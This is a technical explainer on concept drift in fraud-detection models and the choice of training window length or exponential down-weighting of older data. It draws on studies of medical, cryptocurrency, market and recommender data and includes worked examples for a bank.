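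A flexible model can learn detailed patterns that hold in its training period and then disappear. Holzinger and Colletti report evidence for this in portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The networks that were most accurate in their own training period lost accuracy fastest. Networks pretrained on other data, with only a small final part fitted to the task, were less accurate at first but lost accuracy more slowly.

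A model whose performance declines faster can still be the better model. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease among 1.1 million patients in England. They trained on patients whose prediction date fell in 2000 or earlier and tested on each year up to 2010. AUROC fell for every model as the gap between training and testing grew. It fell more for BEHRT, a deep-learning model that reads a patient's medical history in order, than for conventional risk scores, but BEHRT was still the best model at the end. With a random split, its AUROC for heart failure had been 0.954, against 0.895 for the best conventional score, so it could fall much further than the others and still be higher.

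In EMDOT, the complex models that logistic regression overtook had led it by less than 0.02 with random splits. The neural networks were also tiny, with apparently only three or five hidden units, so the results are weak evidence about large modern ones. For a bank, such a reversal matters only if it happens before the next retraining. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month has no reason to give up a better model because a simpler one would perform better after four years.

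### Training on single years

The bank can also keep the test year fixed and change only the training year, as in step 2 of the backtest. This means reading down one column of the table.

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong to train a separate boosted-tree model for each year from 2008 to 2017. They tested every model on patients from 2018.

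| Training year | AUROC for death | Average error for length of stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.852 | 2.719 |
| 2013 | 0.881 | not given |
| 2016 | not given | 2.619 |
| 2017 | 0.878 | 2.619 |

The 2013 model had the highest AUROC for predicting death, although it was four years older than the newest model, from 2017. Zhao and colleagues infer that the 2013 patients were the most suitable for predicting 2018 outcomes, but the difference is too small to support this. Their data average about 9,800 admissions and 1,700 deaths a year, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.005. The standard error of the difference is smaller because both models were scored on the same patients, but a gap of 0.003 could still easily be chance. The paper reports no confidence intervals for this comparison and doesn't mention making the training years equal in size.

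The 2008 model's low score is harder to dismiss because it is 0.027 below the 2017 model's. The error for length of stay also fell fairly steadily as the training year became more recent, by just under 4% in all. So ten-year-old data were clearly worse than recent data, but five-year-old data were about as good as the previous year's for predicting death.

An older study of a Swiss intensive-care unit found that the age of the training data mattered even less. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), Hyland, Faltys and colleagues trained eight models, one for each year from 2008 to 2015, on 2,366 patients each, and tested them on patients from 2016. Models trained on later years performed only slightly better. The researchers also compared precision at fixed levels of recall, which is closer to what a bank needs than AUROC, and found no clear drift in it.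 Their formal tests for drift carry little weight because they use only eight values.

Models trained on other hospital data deteriorated much faster. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888 on data from 2020, and one trained on all records up to 2015 had 0.824. That is a difference of 0.064 over four years, whereas the 2013 and 2017 models in Hong Kong showed no measurable difference. The paper identifies a systemic shift in its data in 2016, which only the newer model's training data covered. Models trained on a single period did worse still, losing more than 17% of their performance when their training data were eight years older than the test data. This agrees with the EMDOT results in which sliding-window models performed comparatively worse as they aged.

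### A fraud study in which every model declined

In the most recent fraud figures, the size of the decline also depends on the metric. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* used a public set of about 590,000 online payments. It applied a model trained on the first 60% of them, unchanged, to four successive later windows and compared it with models retrained on each window. From the first window to the fourth, F1 fell by 24% to 30%, depending on the model, and PR-AUC fell by 45% to 49%.

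The original model's F1 fell from 0.27 on the first window to 0.20 on the fourth. A model retrained on the third window scored 0.22 on the fourth, so retraining recovered about 0.02 of the 0.07 lost. The study reports an overall F1 advantage of 6% to 10% for retraining, but that range includes retrained models scored on windows earlier than their training data.

Ageing does not explain the rest of the decline, because every model declined, including the one trained on the fourth window. That model did worse on its own training period than on the first window, which was not in its training data. In the table of training and test periods, the fourth window is a column that is harder for every model, like 2023 in the invented example. Retraining more often can do little about this.

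A lower fraud rate explains part of the difficulty. The rate was 4.3% in the first window and 3.8% in the fourth, which lowers the chance level of PR-AUC by about 13%. But F1 and PR-AUC kept falling from the third window to the fourth, even though the fraud rate rose from 3.1% to 3.8%.

The type of model probably matters more. These were isolation forests, which ignore fraud labels and flag payments that look unusual. If honest payments become more varied, such a model will give more of them high scores, even if fraud looks the same. A random forest in the same study, a set of decision trees that does use the labels, had no significant drop in AUROC in any of the four windows. AUROC can hide a loss among the highest scores, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a bank's model trained on labelled fraud would not necessarily lose a quarter of its F1 over a similar period.

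### Recall and calibration as a model ages

Most of these studies report AUROC, which can stay steady while a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a study of customers leaving a mobile operator, reports that precision at a fixed threshold fell sharply while recall hardly changed. The drop appeared between the first and second test periods, and indicators of change in the inputs did not explain it. Fewer customers may have left, which would lower precision without affecting recall. The test periods were six months long and started one month apart, so the first two shared five months. A sharp drop between them implies that the last month of the second period was very different from the first month of the first.

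The English heart study shows a related problem with calibration, which means, for example, whether 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually fall ill. Li and colleagues repeated their test with models updated every year, leaving a realistic five-year gap for outcomes to become known. AUROC then varied by less than 2% from year to year, but updating barely improved calibration. They conclude that retraining cannot correct for changes in the base rate, which were substantial for heart failure.

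That conclusion is too general. The records began in 1985, and each update seems to have added one year to a training set that already covered about 15, so the average base rate changed slowly. The five-year gap also left even the newest cases out of date. A short sliding window would have followed the change more closely but could not have removed the delay. If a bank uses a fixed threshold, poor calibration changes the number of alerts and therefore recall. The bank should therefore report AUROC in one table and, in another, recall at the threshold it would have used on each deployment date.

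### What model age predicts

Older models usually do worse than newer ones on the same cases when researchers average over many deployment dates or compare training years that are far enough apart. The Hong Kong results show that older models do not always do worse when the gap is only a few years.

A model's age is a poor predictor of how much performance it will lose. An extra year changed AUROC by about 1% at the Oxfordshire hospitals. Four years led to no measurable loss in Hong Kong but a loss of 0.064 in the data with a shift in 2016. Age also does not predict when performance will drop suddenly. The lung-cancer models that relied on the ten-digit codes all had a sudden drop in 2003, whether they were two or ten years old.

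The effect of age also depends on the training window. In five of the eight EMDOT tasks, models trained on a four-year window did as well as or slightly better than models trained on all history at age zero, but then fell behind. Testing only on fresh data will therefore tend to favour windows that are too short, so a bank should compare windows at the ages its models will reach, from the first day of use to the day before the next retraining.

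For each model age, the bank can use the average recall in its table as an estimate of performance and the lowest recall as a warning of how poor it could be. In the invented table, the four one-year-old models average 68.5% recall, but range from 57% to 76%.

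## How one-off events affect a model trained on a short window

One unusual month makes up a third of a three-month training window but less than 3% of a 36-month window. Its effect on the bank's model depends on whether the month is inside the window, has just left it, or comes after training.

### Before, during and after its stay in the window

Suppose 2% of the bank's payments are fraudulent in every month except June 2026, when 8% are. (Real rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank receives the same number of payments each month, and labels take a month to arrive, so the first model trained on June's payments goes into use on 1 August. With a three-month window, the bank also uses June's payments to train the September and October models, then drops them for the model that starts on 1 November.

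When a window of W months includes June, the window's average fraud rate is 2 + 6/W percent. The table shows how each model would perform in a normal month with 100,000 payments. The 10% threshold and the two bell curves are the same as in the earlier example of quiet months.

| Training window | Fraud rate in the window | Recall | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, with June | 4.0% | 88% | 5,080 |
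| 12 months, with June | 2.5% | 84% | 3,980 |
| 36 months, with June | 2.2% | 83% | 3,700 |
| Any length, without June | 2.0% | 83% | 3,560 |

When the model is retrained on 1 November, the three-month estimate of the fraud rate drops from 4% to 2%, although nothing outside the model has changed. Alerts fall by 30% and recall falls by five percentage points. For a payment whose inputs are four times as common among frauds as among genuine payments, the October model gives a fraud probability of 14% and the November model gives 8%. The bank would therefore flag that payment on 31 October and let it through the next day.

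A longer window spreads the distortion over more months instead of removing it. The estimate is too high by 2 points for three months with a three-month window, by half a point for twelve months with a twelve-month window, and by a sixth of a point for 36 months with a 36-month window. The monthly errors add up to 6 points in each case, but the squared errors add up to 12, 3 and 1, so the shortest window is the worst by that measure.

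Window length matters much less during the event, because the model used in June was trained only on earlier data. If June has more frauds than usual but they resemble ordinary ones, recall stays at 83%. A threshold suited to an 8% fraud rate would raise recall to 92% and catch nearly 800 more frauds that month. If the frauds are unlike any in the training data, the model may miss almost all of them, and a longer window helps only if it includes a similar event.

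### Patterns that hold only during the event

An event can also change which inputs predict fraud. Suppose the bank sees 1,000 gift-card purchases a month, of which 20 are normally fraudulent. In June, a gang buys gift cards with stolen card numbers, and 500 of the month's 1,000 purchases are fraudulent. The fraud rate for gift cards is then 18% in a three-month window that includes June, 6% in a twelve-month window and 3.3% in a 36-month window.

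A flexible model, such as a large decision tree, can put gift cards in a group of their own. If it does, the three-month model flags every gift-card purchase at a threshold of 10%. Once the gang has moved on, this produces 980 false alarms a month and catches 20 frauds. If investigators can check only a fixed number of alerts, gift-card purchases take the place of payments that are more likely to be fraudulent, and recall falls. Changing the threshold won't fix this, because the model now ranks payments in the wrong order. A small tree with only a few splits might never separate gift cards from other purchases, so June's data would affect it less.

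The lung-cancer models that depended on disease codes had a similar weakness, but their input was useful for years before it vanished. A one-off event can make a model depend on a short-lived input within a month if the training window is short enough.

### The closure of a dark market

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) describes a real event that came after training. The paper introduced the Elliptic data that Bhatt and Sharma later used. The data have 49 time steps about two weeks apart, each a snapshot of less than three hours. As in the forward split described earlier, Weber and colleagues trained models on steps 1 to 34 and tested them on steps 35 to 49. By the calendar dates that Liang and colleagues recovered, the training data end on 18 March 2017 and the test runs from 31 March to 2 October 2017.

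Over the whole test period, the random forest had a recall of 67% and a precision of 96%. But at step 43, around July 2017, a dark market (a website that sells illegal goods, usually for Bitcoin) suddenly closed, and every method did poorly from then on. Weber and colleagues also retrained the random forest after every test step, assuming that the true labels were available immediately, but it still could not reliably find new illicit transactions. Weber and colleagues don't say whether the training window grew or slid forward, so we can't attribute the result to a long or a short window.

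Later studies confirm the failure. *GuiltyWalker* and *EasyDGL* give figures for different models, and *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) gives results for individual steps. The model in the table is GraphSAGE, a neural network that also uses information about neighbouring transactions.

| Time step | Illicit share | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% |
| 38 | 14.7% | 58% |
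| 42 | 11.1% | 36% |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4% |

Recall was already falling before the market closed, so the closure doesn't account for the whole decline. The figures are also approximate, because Maganti's counts for the separate test steps add up to about 2,000 fewer labelled transactions than the paper's total.

Maganti blames the collapse on the fall in the illicit share, which left the model with an outdated threshold. But the table shows that by step 49 the illicit share was back to its level in the training data, and recall was still only 4%. A lower illicit share also does not in itself reduce recall. A new threshold would not have helped much either. Even the best threshold for steps 43 to 49, chosen in hindsight, gave an F1 of only 0.07. The average precision, which is close to PR-AUC, was 0.031, about what random scoring would give. The outdated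 thresholds that Bhatt and Sharma studied on the same data therefore can't be the main cause. Maganti also attributes the fall in the illicit share to events in early 2019, including a slump in Bitcoin prices, but the data end more than a year before that.

A better explanation is that the illicit transactions themselves changed. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) kept the mix of illicit and licit transactions fixed in every test batch. Their model gave a set of plausible labels for each transaction, and after the closure the sets for illicit transactions no longer reliably included the right label. They conclude that the new illicit transactions look different, which is a concept shift. Their model was trained only on steps 1 to 12, so it was also more than a year old by the time of the closure.

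This would also explain why retraining helped so little. By Maganti's counts, steps 43 to 46 contain only about 40 illicit transactions, compared with more than 3,400 in the original training data. A model trained on all history would have seen thousands of illicit transactions of the old kind but very few of the new, while one trained only on the steps since the closure would have had very few illicit examples of any kind.

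Changing the model's inputs helped somewhat. *GuiltyWalker* (2021) reports that a random forest with the standard inputs never reached an F1 above 0.25 from step 43 onwards. Adding inputs that measure how close a transaction is to known illicit ones raised F1 by about 10 points on average over steps 43 to 49, and by about 16 points with a selected set of inputs. Such inputs can remain useful when criminals change the form of their transactions, as long as the money still passes near addresses that investigators already know.

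*EasyDGL* (2023) tested several more elaborate models designed for networks that change over time, and all did poorly from step 43. One of them, SpikeNet, had an F1 on illicit transactions of 0.52 in steps 40 to 42, 0.005 in steps 43 to 46, and 0.04 in steps 47 to 49. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 90% over the same steps, so a bank tracking only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

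Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out how Elliptic had calculated most of the inputs and found that many of them include information from after the test period, the same kind of leak that Liang and colleagues found in the address data. The same addresses also occur in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising an address it has already seen. If many of those addresses belonged to the closed market, part of the fall at step 43 may come from losing this advantage, though Šafář and colleagues did not test that. The leaked information can't explain why scores were so low after the closure, because it should have raised those scores too.

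It is also unclear whether the closure was a one-off event. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closing a dark market reduces trading volumes only temporarily. The Elliptic data fit this, since the illicit share recovered within about three months, but recall did not recover in that time. The closure may therefore have reduced the amount of illicit trade only briefly but changed its patterns lastingly, although the data end too soon to tell whether the old patterns came back.

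### Deleting 2020 from market data

Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, tested whether models perform better when an unusual period is removed from their training data. Each trading day, the models ranked about 480 large American stocks by how much their prices would fluctuate over the next five days. Ye trained the models on five-year sliding windows, used the following year for validation, and tested them on the year after that. The first window covered 2016 to 2020, with 2022 as the test year, and the last test year was 2025.

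For each window, Ye deleted one year at a time and retrained the model from scratch, using ten random starting points. As a control, Ye deleted an equal number of training examples at random. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual fluctuations.

Deleting 2020, the year of the COVID-19 crash, from the training data improved the three strongest neural networks in all four test years. No other year had this effect. Deleting an early calm year made little difference, and deleting a recent calm year usually made the forecasts worse. The improvement from deleting 2020 was largest in 2022, even though 2022 was the second most turbulent year in the study. In 2024, the improvement was at most about 3% of the model's score, close to the effect of deleting data at random.

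A standard benchmark with only four parameters did slightly worse without the crisis data, so the data were not bad for every model. Two weaker neural networks gave inconsistent results, and one of them scored about 40% lower in 2022 when Ye deleted the 2020 data. The pattern among the stronger models is consistent with flexible models learning details of 2020 that did not apply later. Ye found that all five networks had memorised more of 2020 than of any other year, but the experiment does not show that this caused the harm.

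It also doesn't show why 2022 benefited most. In that test, 2020 was the newest year in the training window, but in later tests it was older, so the effect of its position can't be separated from the effect of the test year. There was only one crisis year, and Ye deleted all of it, including the calm weeks before the crash. The outcome was a ranking of stocks, so a bank can't use the result to estimate how much recall its fraud model would gain if it dropped the pandemic months from its data.

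One result suggests that removing an event from the training data may harm a model's predictions less than expected. In the test for 2024, a model never trained on the crisis year of 2020 ranked that year's stocks with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on it. The first model could learn most of what it needed to predict 2020 from other years.

### Testing the influence of each month

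A bank can run the same kind of test on its own payments:

1. Train a model on the full window, then retrain it once for each month in the window, leaving that month out.
2. Train further models with the same number of payments and frauds removed at random from the whole window.
3. Move the full window forward by one month and retrain.
4. Score the same later month with all of these models, and compare recall at the fixed threshold and at an equal number of alerts.
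5. Count the payments that one model flags and another does not.

With a twelve-month window, steps 1 and 3 need 14 models for each deployment date. The random deletions in step 2 show how much recall changes only because the bank has less data. If recall changes much more when the bank leaves out June, the content of that month matters. Training the full model several times with different random starting points gives a similar baseline for step 5, since two runs on identical data will disagree about some payments.

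Comparing models at an equal number of alerts again shows whether a difference comes from the threshold or from the ranking. In the worked example, where fraud only became more common, leaving June out of the three-month window removes about 1,500 alerts at the fixed threshold. With the number of alerts held equal, the same payments are flagged either way, because their order doesn't change. In the gift-card example, the flagged payments would still differ, because the ranking itself would change.

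Step 5 is necessary because recall can stay the same even when decisions that matter to customers change. Suppose two models each raise 800 alerts and catch 400 of 500 frauds, but share only 700 of those alerts. Recall is 80% for both, yet 200 payments get a different decision depending on which month was in the window.

Leaving out a month also means removing its data from the inputs of later examples. Ye points out that a model can use days in 2020 as recent history for a forecast in 2021. Deleting every example with 2020 data in its inputs or outcome removed about 25% more examples than deleting only those with 2020 data in the outcome. Similarly, the 30-day average for a payment on 10 July includes most of June, so the bank should also delete early July payments or recalculate their averages without June. If an event lasted from March to May, the bank should leave out all three months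 together. Leaving out only April would have little effect, because the model would learn the same patterns from March and May.

Moving the window drops the oldest month and adds a new one. To separate the effects of these two changes, the bank can train one more model on only the months that both windows share. It should also test the models on more than one later month, because a model trained without June may do better in every ordinary month and then fail when the gift-card gang returns.

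### Keeping, deleting, down-weighting or marking the event

If June has a large influence, the simplest response is still to keep its data. This is right if the change is permanent, and it may be right for a temporary event that could happen again, since June may contain the bank's only examples of that kind of fraud. However, keeping the data leaves the distortion described above, which is greatest in a short window.

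Deleting June removes the distortion, but it also removes two-thirds of the frauds in the three-month window, 27% of those in the twelve-month window and 10% of those in the 36-month window. The bank can partly make up for the loss by going back one month further, so that it still trains on three months. The replacement month is older, but when behaviour drifts slowly, its age matters less than losing a third of the payments.

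Giving June less weight is a compromise between keeping it and leaving it out. If each June payment counts half as much as the others, the fraud rate in the three-month window is (2 + 2 + 4)/2.5, or 3.2%, and at a quarter of the weight it is 2.7%. The model still learns from June's frauds, but the bank has to choose the weight, and the leave-one-out test only compares full weight with none. Weighting by age is not a substitute, because it treats June like any other month of the same age and gives it the most weight when it is newest.

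The bank can also add an indicator, an input that equals 1 for payments in June and 0 for all others. In logistic regression, the indicator can account for June's higher fraud rate, so estimates for later payments return to normal at once while the model still learns from the other inputs for June's frauds. This works if every kind of fraud became more common by about the same factor. The model can still learn from June that gift cards are risky, unless the bank also lets the effect of gift cards differ in that month. A large decision tree can learn this difference by splitting on the indicator, but later payments would then never reach the branches for June, so the effect would be close to deleting the month's data. Setting the indicator to 1 during a future event would assume that the new event resembles the old one.

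Ye compared only keeping and deleting, so the case for the other two responses rests on reasoning rather than measurements. For flexible models, the evidence favours deletion when the event is clearly over. Deleting unusual periods routinely is risky, however. In the Bitcoin data, deleting the steps after the closure as abnormal would have removed the only examples of the new illicit transactions.

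### Deciding before the event is over

On 1 August the bank learns that 8% of June's payments were fraudulent. The thousands of frauds behind that figure are good evidence that the rise was real, but they don't show how long it will last. If the bank believes the fraud rate will stay at 8% with probability p and otherwise return to 2%, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 2 + 6p percent.

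A plain average over W months gives 2 + 6/W percent, which is the same formula with p = 1/W. A bank that uses a three-month window therefore acts as if a new change had a one-in-three chance of lasting, while a twelve-month window implies a one-in-twelve chance. If the rise does last, the three-month estimate reaches 8% at the third retraining, when the twelve-month estimate is still only 3.5%. But a temporary rise also pushes the three-month estimate further from the true rate.

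Automatic monitors may not warn of a sudden event in time. Szandala and Raczkowski tested several that need no labels, including one that tracks the share of transactions the model predicts to be illicit and others that track which parts of the transaction network the model relies on. None gave an alarm before or at the closure of the dark market in any of 15 runs. When they created a gradual change in the same data, their main monitor gave an alarm a median of 27 steps before the model's accuracy fell. The method works only if the model begins to rely on different evidence while it still gives the right answers, and a sudden closure leaves no time for that.

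Knowing the cause is often more useful. If June's frauds came from one stolen batch of card numbers and the bank has since replaced those cards, it has good reason to think the event is over. If the bank doesn't know the cause, it can train one model with June's data and another without it, then run both on the same payments. July's labels arrive on 1 September and give the first real evidence of which model is better. Investigators' findings come sooner, but they mostly cover payments that the current model already flags, so they could miss a new kind of fraud.

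## How to choose a window or give older data less weight

The simplest way to choose a training window is to try several lengths in a backtest and compare them at an equal number of alerts. When the difference between two windows' results is within the noise, the bank should use the longer one, unless the shorter one clearly performs better in recent months.

When two windows perform almost equally well in a backtest, the bank chooses the longer one. Backtests tend to understate the value of a longer window because the rarest types of fraud may not recur in any of the test months. Long windows are also less sensitive to a single unusual month, and in several of the medical datasets, models trained on them held up better over time. But an average over three years can hide a concept shift from the last few months, so the bank has to look at those months separately.

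### Applying the rule

In this invented example, the bank tests four windows over 36 months. The last column compares each window's average recall with that of the twelve-month window, which has the highest average, and gives a 95% interval from a block bootstrap.

| Window | Average recall | Worst month | Average, last six months | Difference from 12 months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 72% | 35% | 76% | −9 (−14 to −4) |
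| 6 months | 77% | 48% | 79% | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| 12 months | 81% | 60% | 80% | – |
| 24 months | 80% | 64% | 78% | −1 (−4 to 2) |

The intervals rule out the 3- and 6-month windows but don't show whether 12 or 24 months is better. In the last six months, the 12-month window led by two points. If the monthly differences vary and correlate as much as in the earlier backtest example, a six-month average has a standard error of about four points, so that lead is weak evidence for the 12-month window. The bank should choose 24 months.

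Suppose that the 24-month window had averaged 66% in the last six months instead of 78%. Its average over all 36 months would fall only from 80% to 78%, but it would trail the twelve-month window by 14 points in those six months, a gap of more than three standard errors. The bank should then choose the twelve-month window and repeat the comparison later, because that window's advantage is temporary.

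The worst month is less reliable than the averages because it is a single result. With 500 frauds a month, a recall of 60% has a standard error of about two points, so a gap between 60% and 64% is weak evidence of a real difference, while a gap between 35% and 64% is strong evidence. With 15 frauds a month, the standard error is about 13 points, and the worst-month column is nearly useless.

When two windows perform about equally well, it is reasonable to choose the one that trains faster. A bank that retrains every night may accept a window that performs slightly worse if training takes a tenth of the time.

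### A window for each type of model

The best window length also depends on the model, so a bank that compares several types of model on one window may pick the wrong type. *Are We Forgetting Something?* (Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals, 2022) gives an example from recommender systems, which suggest articles or products to website visitors. The study treated window length as another setting to tune. It tested up to seven algorithms on data from two news sites and three online shops, once with all the available data and once with the window that did best on a validation period.

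The table shows results for Adressa, a news dataset covering seven days. The score is higher when the item a visitor viewed next is near the top of a list of ten recommendations.

| Algorithm | Tuned window (hours) | Score, all data | Score, tuned window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 1 | 0.37 | 12.57 |
| EASEr, a linear model | 3 | 0.82 | 6.98 |
| Similar items, with older views faded at prediction | 5 | 0.60 | 6.44 |
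| Similar items | 5 | 0.44 | 5.40 |
| Rules about which item follows which | 18 | 3.59 | 4.53 |
| Similar items, with older views also faded in training | 117 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| GRU4Rec, a neural network for sequences | 121 | 4.06 | 3.87 |

Tuning the window almost reversed the ranking of the algorithms. The list of popular items went from last place to first, and the neural network from first to last. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after tuning was −0.71 on this news site and −0.43 on the other. Before tuning, algorithms that ignore time were recommending last week's news, whereas those that use the order or age of views already gave old data less weight and gained little from a shorter window. At the three shops, where products stay relevant for months, the ranking didn't change.

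Tuning the window does not always improve the score. GRU4Rec scored lower after tuning on both news sites and at one shop. It was the only algorithm that did not finish its search in the six hours allowed, so its windows may have been poorly chosen. Even with its original scores, it would have ranked only one place higher on each news site. At the cosmetics shop, tuning cut EASEr's window from about four months to 16 days, and its score fell from 4.84 to 4.60. The shorter window was chosen using a single validation period and did worse afterwards, a mistake that the preference for longer windows guards against. Verachtert and colleagues also used only one test period per dataset and list this as a limitation.

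Live trials confirmed the result for lists of popular items. On one news site, a one-hour window drew 7% more clicks than the three-hour window the engineers had chosen by hand. On another, a two-hour window beat windows of six and ten hours by 7% to 8% over two weeks.

Shorter windows can reduce how much of the catalogue a model covers. On the second news site, the rules about successive items covered 48% of the catalogue when trained on all the data but 24% with the tuned window, because older items had dropped out of the training data. Shorter windows can also save time. At one shop, the same algorithm took 94 seconds with a shorter window instead of 953, and scored slightly higher.

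### ADWIN: cutting the window when an average changes

A window chosen by backtest stays the same length until someone repeats the test. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, an algorithm that adjusts the length as data arrive. ADWIN tracks a single series of numbers, such as a 1 for each fraud the model missed and a 0 for each one it caught.

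When a new value arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window. It then splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares the averages of the two parts. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any point, ADWIN drops the oldest values and compares again. Otherwise it keeps everything, so the window grows as long as nothing seems to change. A faster version checks only some of the split points.

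For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ limits how often the algorithm cuts the window when nothing has changed. Suppose δ is 0.002 and the share of frauds the bank's model misses has risen 15 percentage points, from 20% to 35%. With 500 frauds in each part, the threshold is 17 points, so ADWIN keeps the old data. With 1,000 in each part, the threshold is about 12 points, so ADWIN drops the old data.

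This rule is cautious. With 500 frauds in each part, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so ADWIN drops the older part only when the averages differ by about six standard errors. In the earlier calculation, old cases began to do harm at a difference of about one standard error. ADWIN needs the wider margin because it makes so many comparisons, but it will keep some harmful data for a long time. At 500 frauds a month, the bank in this example would wait more than a month after the change, plus the delay in the labels, before ADWIN dropped the old data.

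One-off events cause a different problem. If June is unusual enough, ADWIN drops all the data from before June, and if July is normal, it then drops June as well. The bank is left with only July's data, although the data from before June were still useful. ADWIN can also miss a change that doesn't affect the average, such as one type of fraud becoming harder to catch while another becomes easier.

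### CALIPER: waiting for enough new data

After an alarm signals that behaviour has changed, a bank that wants to retrain only on new data has to decide how long to wait. Too little data gives an unreliable model, but the outdated one stays in use while the bank waits. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a test of whether there is enough new data that doesn't require training the model itself. It relies on another method, such as ADWIN, to raise the alarm.

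CALIPER is designed for streams of measurements in which the present state largely determines the next one, as in a machine. In such a stream, similar states should lead to similar next states. Each time a measurement arrives, CALIPER checks whether the data since the alarm show this:

1. It rescales the data since the alarm and sets aside the newest step, which it will try to predict from the step before. All earlier pairs of successive steps serve as examples.
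2. It gives each example the weight exp(−θr), where r is how far the example's starting state lies from the current one, relative to the average distance. At θ = 0 all examples count equally, and at θ = 16 the nearest ones dominate.
3. It calculates the effective number of examples at θ = 16, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. It continues only if this is at least 3(d + 1), where d is the number of measurements per step. With five sensors, the minimum is 18.
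4. It fits a weighted linear regression for each of seven values of θ between 0 and 16, predicts the newest step with each, and adds each error to a running total for that θ.
5. It triggers retraining if the total error never rises as θ increases, that is, if relying on nearer examples never makes the predictions worse.

Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed number of steps (128, 512 or 2,048) after each alarm. The table gives the mean squared error of a small neural network when ADWIN raised the alarms.

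| Data | CALIPER | 128 steps | 512 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion capture | 7.11 | 9.89 | 23.89 | 11.05 |
| Simulated chemical plant | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Car sensors | 2.09 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Chaotic systems | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

No fixed window length was best on all four datasets. A window of 512 steps was the best fixed choice for the chemical plant data and by far the worst for the motion capture data. CALIPER had the lowest error on three of the four datasets and was within 1% of the lowest on the car data.

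CALIPER sometimes did worse than the best fixed window, although the paper's summary describes it as consistently matching or exceeding the best fixed size. With a Transformer, a larger type of neural network, its error on the chaotic systems was 0.55, against 0.47 for a fixed window of 512 steps. With an ensemble of trees on the chemical plant data, its error was 1.82, against 1.65 for a fixed window of 128 steps. Still, nobody could have known beforehand which fixed length would be best. The other alternative, updating the model a little after every step, gave erratic results. The small network's error on the motion capture data was 413, but the Transformer's error on the car data was lower than with CALIPER.

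CALIPER would suit a bank's hourly payment totals better than its individual payments, because one customer's purchase does little to predict the next customer's. It also does not use labels, so it could accept a set of new payments that contains hardly any frauds. Fujiwara and colleagues designed the method only for sudden changes, and they add that distances between states become unreliable when there are very many inputs. CALIPER discards all data from before the alarm, although some older cases can still help in the first weeks after a modest change.

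### Weights that halve with age

A training window gives full weight to every payment up to a certain age and leaves out older ones. Exponential weighting instead halves a payment's weight each time its age increases by a fixed period, called the half-life. Most training software accepts a weight for each case and multiplies that case's error by it.

The effective-size formula that CALIPER uses can also be used to compare such weights with a window. With a six-month half-life, each month counts 0.891 times as much as the month after it. The effective size is then (1 + 0.891)/(1 − 0.891), or about 17.3 months, so the estimate has as much sampling error as a plain average over 17.3 months. If the newest month counts as one month old, the mean age of the data is 1/(1 − 0.891), or 9.2 months. A plain window of 17.3 months has the same mean age, (17.3 + 1)/2.

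When a fraud rate rises steadily, exponential weights and the matching window give exactly the same squared error for every half-life, because the error depends only on the effective size and mean age of the data. The best half-life is therefore the one that matches the best window. A half-life of one month corresponds to a window of three months, 4.1 months to twelve, and 8.3 months to 24. A bank that replaces a twelve-month window with a twelve-month half-life is making a much bigger change than it may realise, since the new weights correspond to a window of almost three years.

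Weights do change how an unusual month enters and leaves the training data. In the earlier example, 8% of payments were fraudulent in June and 2% in every other month. The table shows the fraud rate the bank would estimate at each retraining.

| Model goes into use | Three-month window | One-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 September | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 October | 4.0% | 2.8% |
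| 1 November | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 1 December | 2.0% | 2.2% |

With weights, June's influence shrinks gradually, so it causes no sudden drop on 1 November. The error is larger at the start, because June gets half the total weight when it is the newest month. The squared errors add up to 12 either way, so weighting only changes how the error is spread over time.

After a permanent change, exponential weights adapt faster than a fixed window at first, but more slowly later. For example, three months after the change, older data make up 75% of a twelve-month window, but 61% of the weighted data with the matching half-life of 4.1 months. After a year, the window contains no data from before the change, but those data still have 13% of the exponential weight.

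If fraud rates move up and down at random instead of rising steadily, giving older data less weight produces slightly less error than using a window. With random monthly changes of 0.2 percentage points and 500 payments a month, the squared error is about 12% lower than with the matching twelve-month window.

Old conditions also keep some influence. With a six-month half-life, about 14% of the total weight falls on months that the matching window would have dropped. A payment two years older than the newest counts one-sixteenth as much, so 160 frauds from that time count as ten. How much these old frauds help depends on which other payments resemble them. If a decision tree groups them only with payments from the same months, the weights shrink frauds and genuine payments equally, so the group's fraud rate stays the same. If the group also contains many recent genuine payments, those will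 outweigh the old frauds and lower the score.

### Learning which old cases to keep

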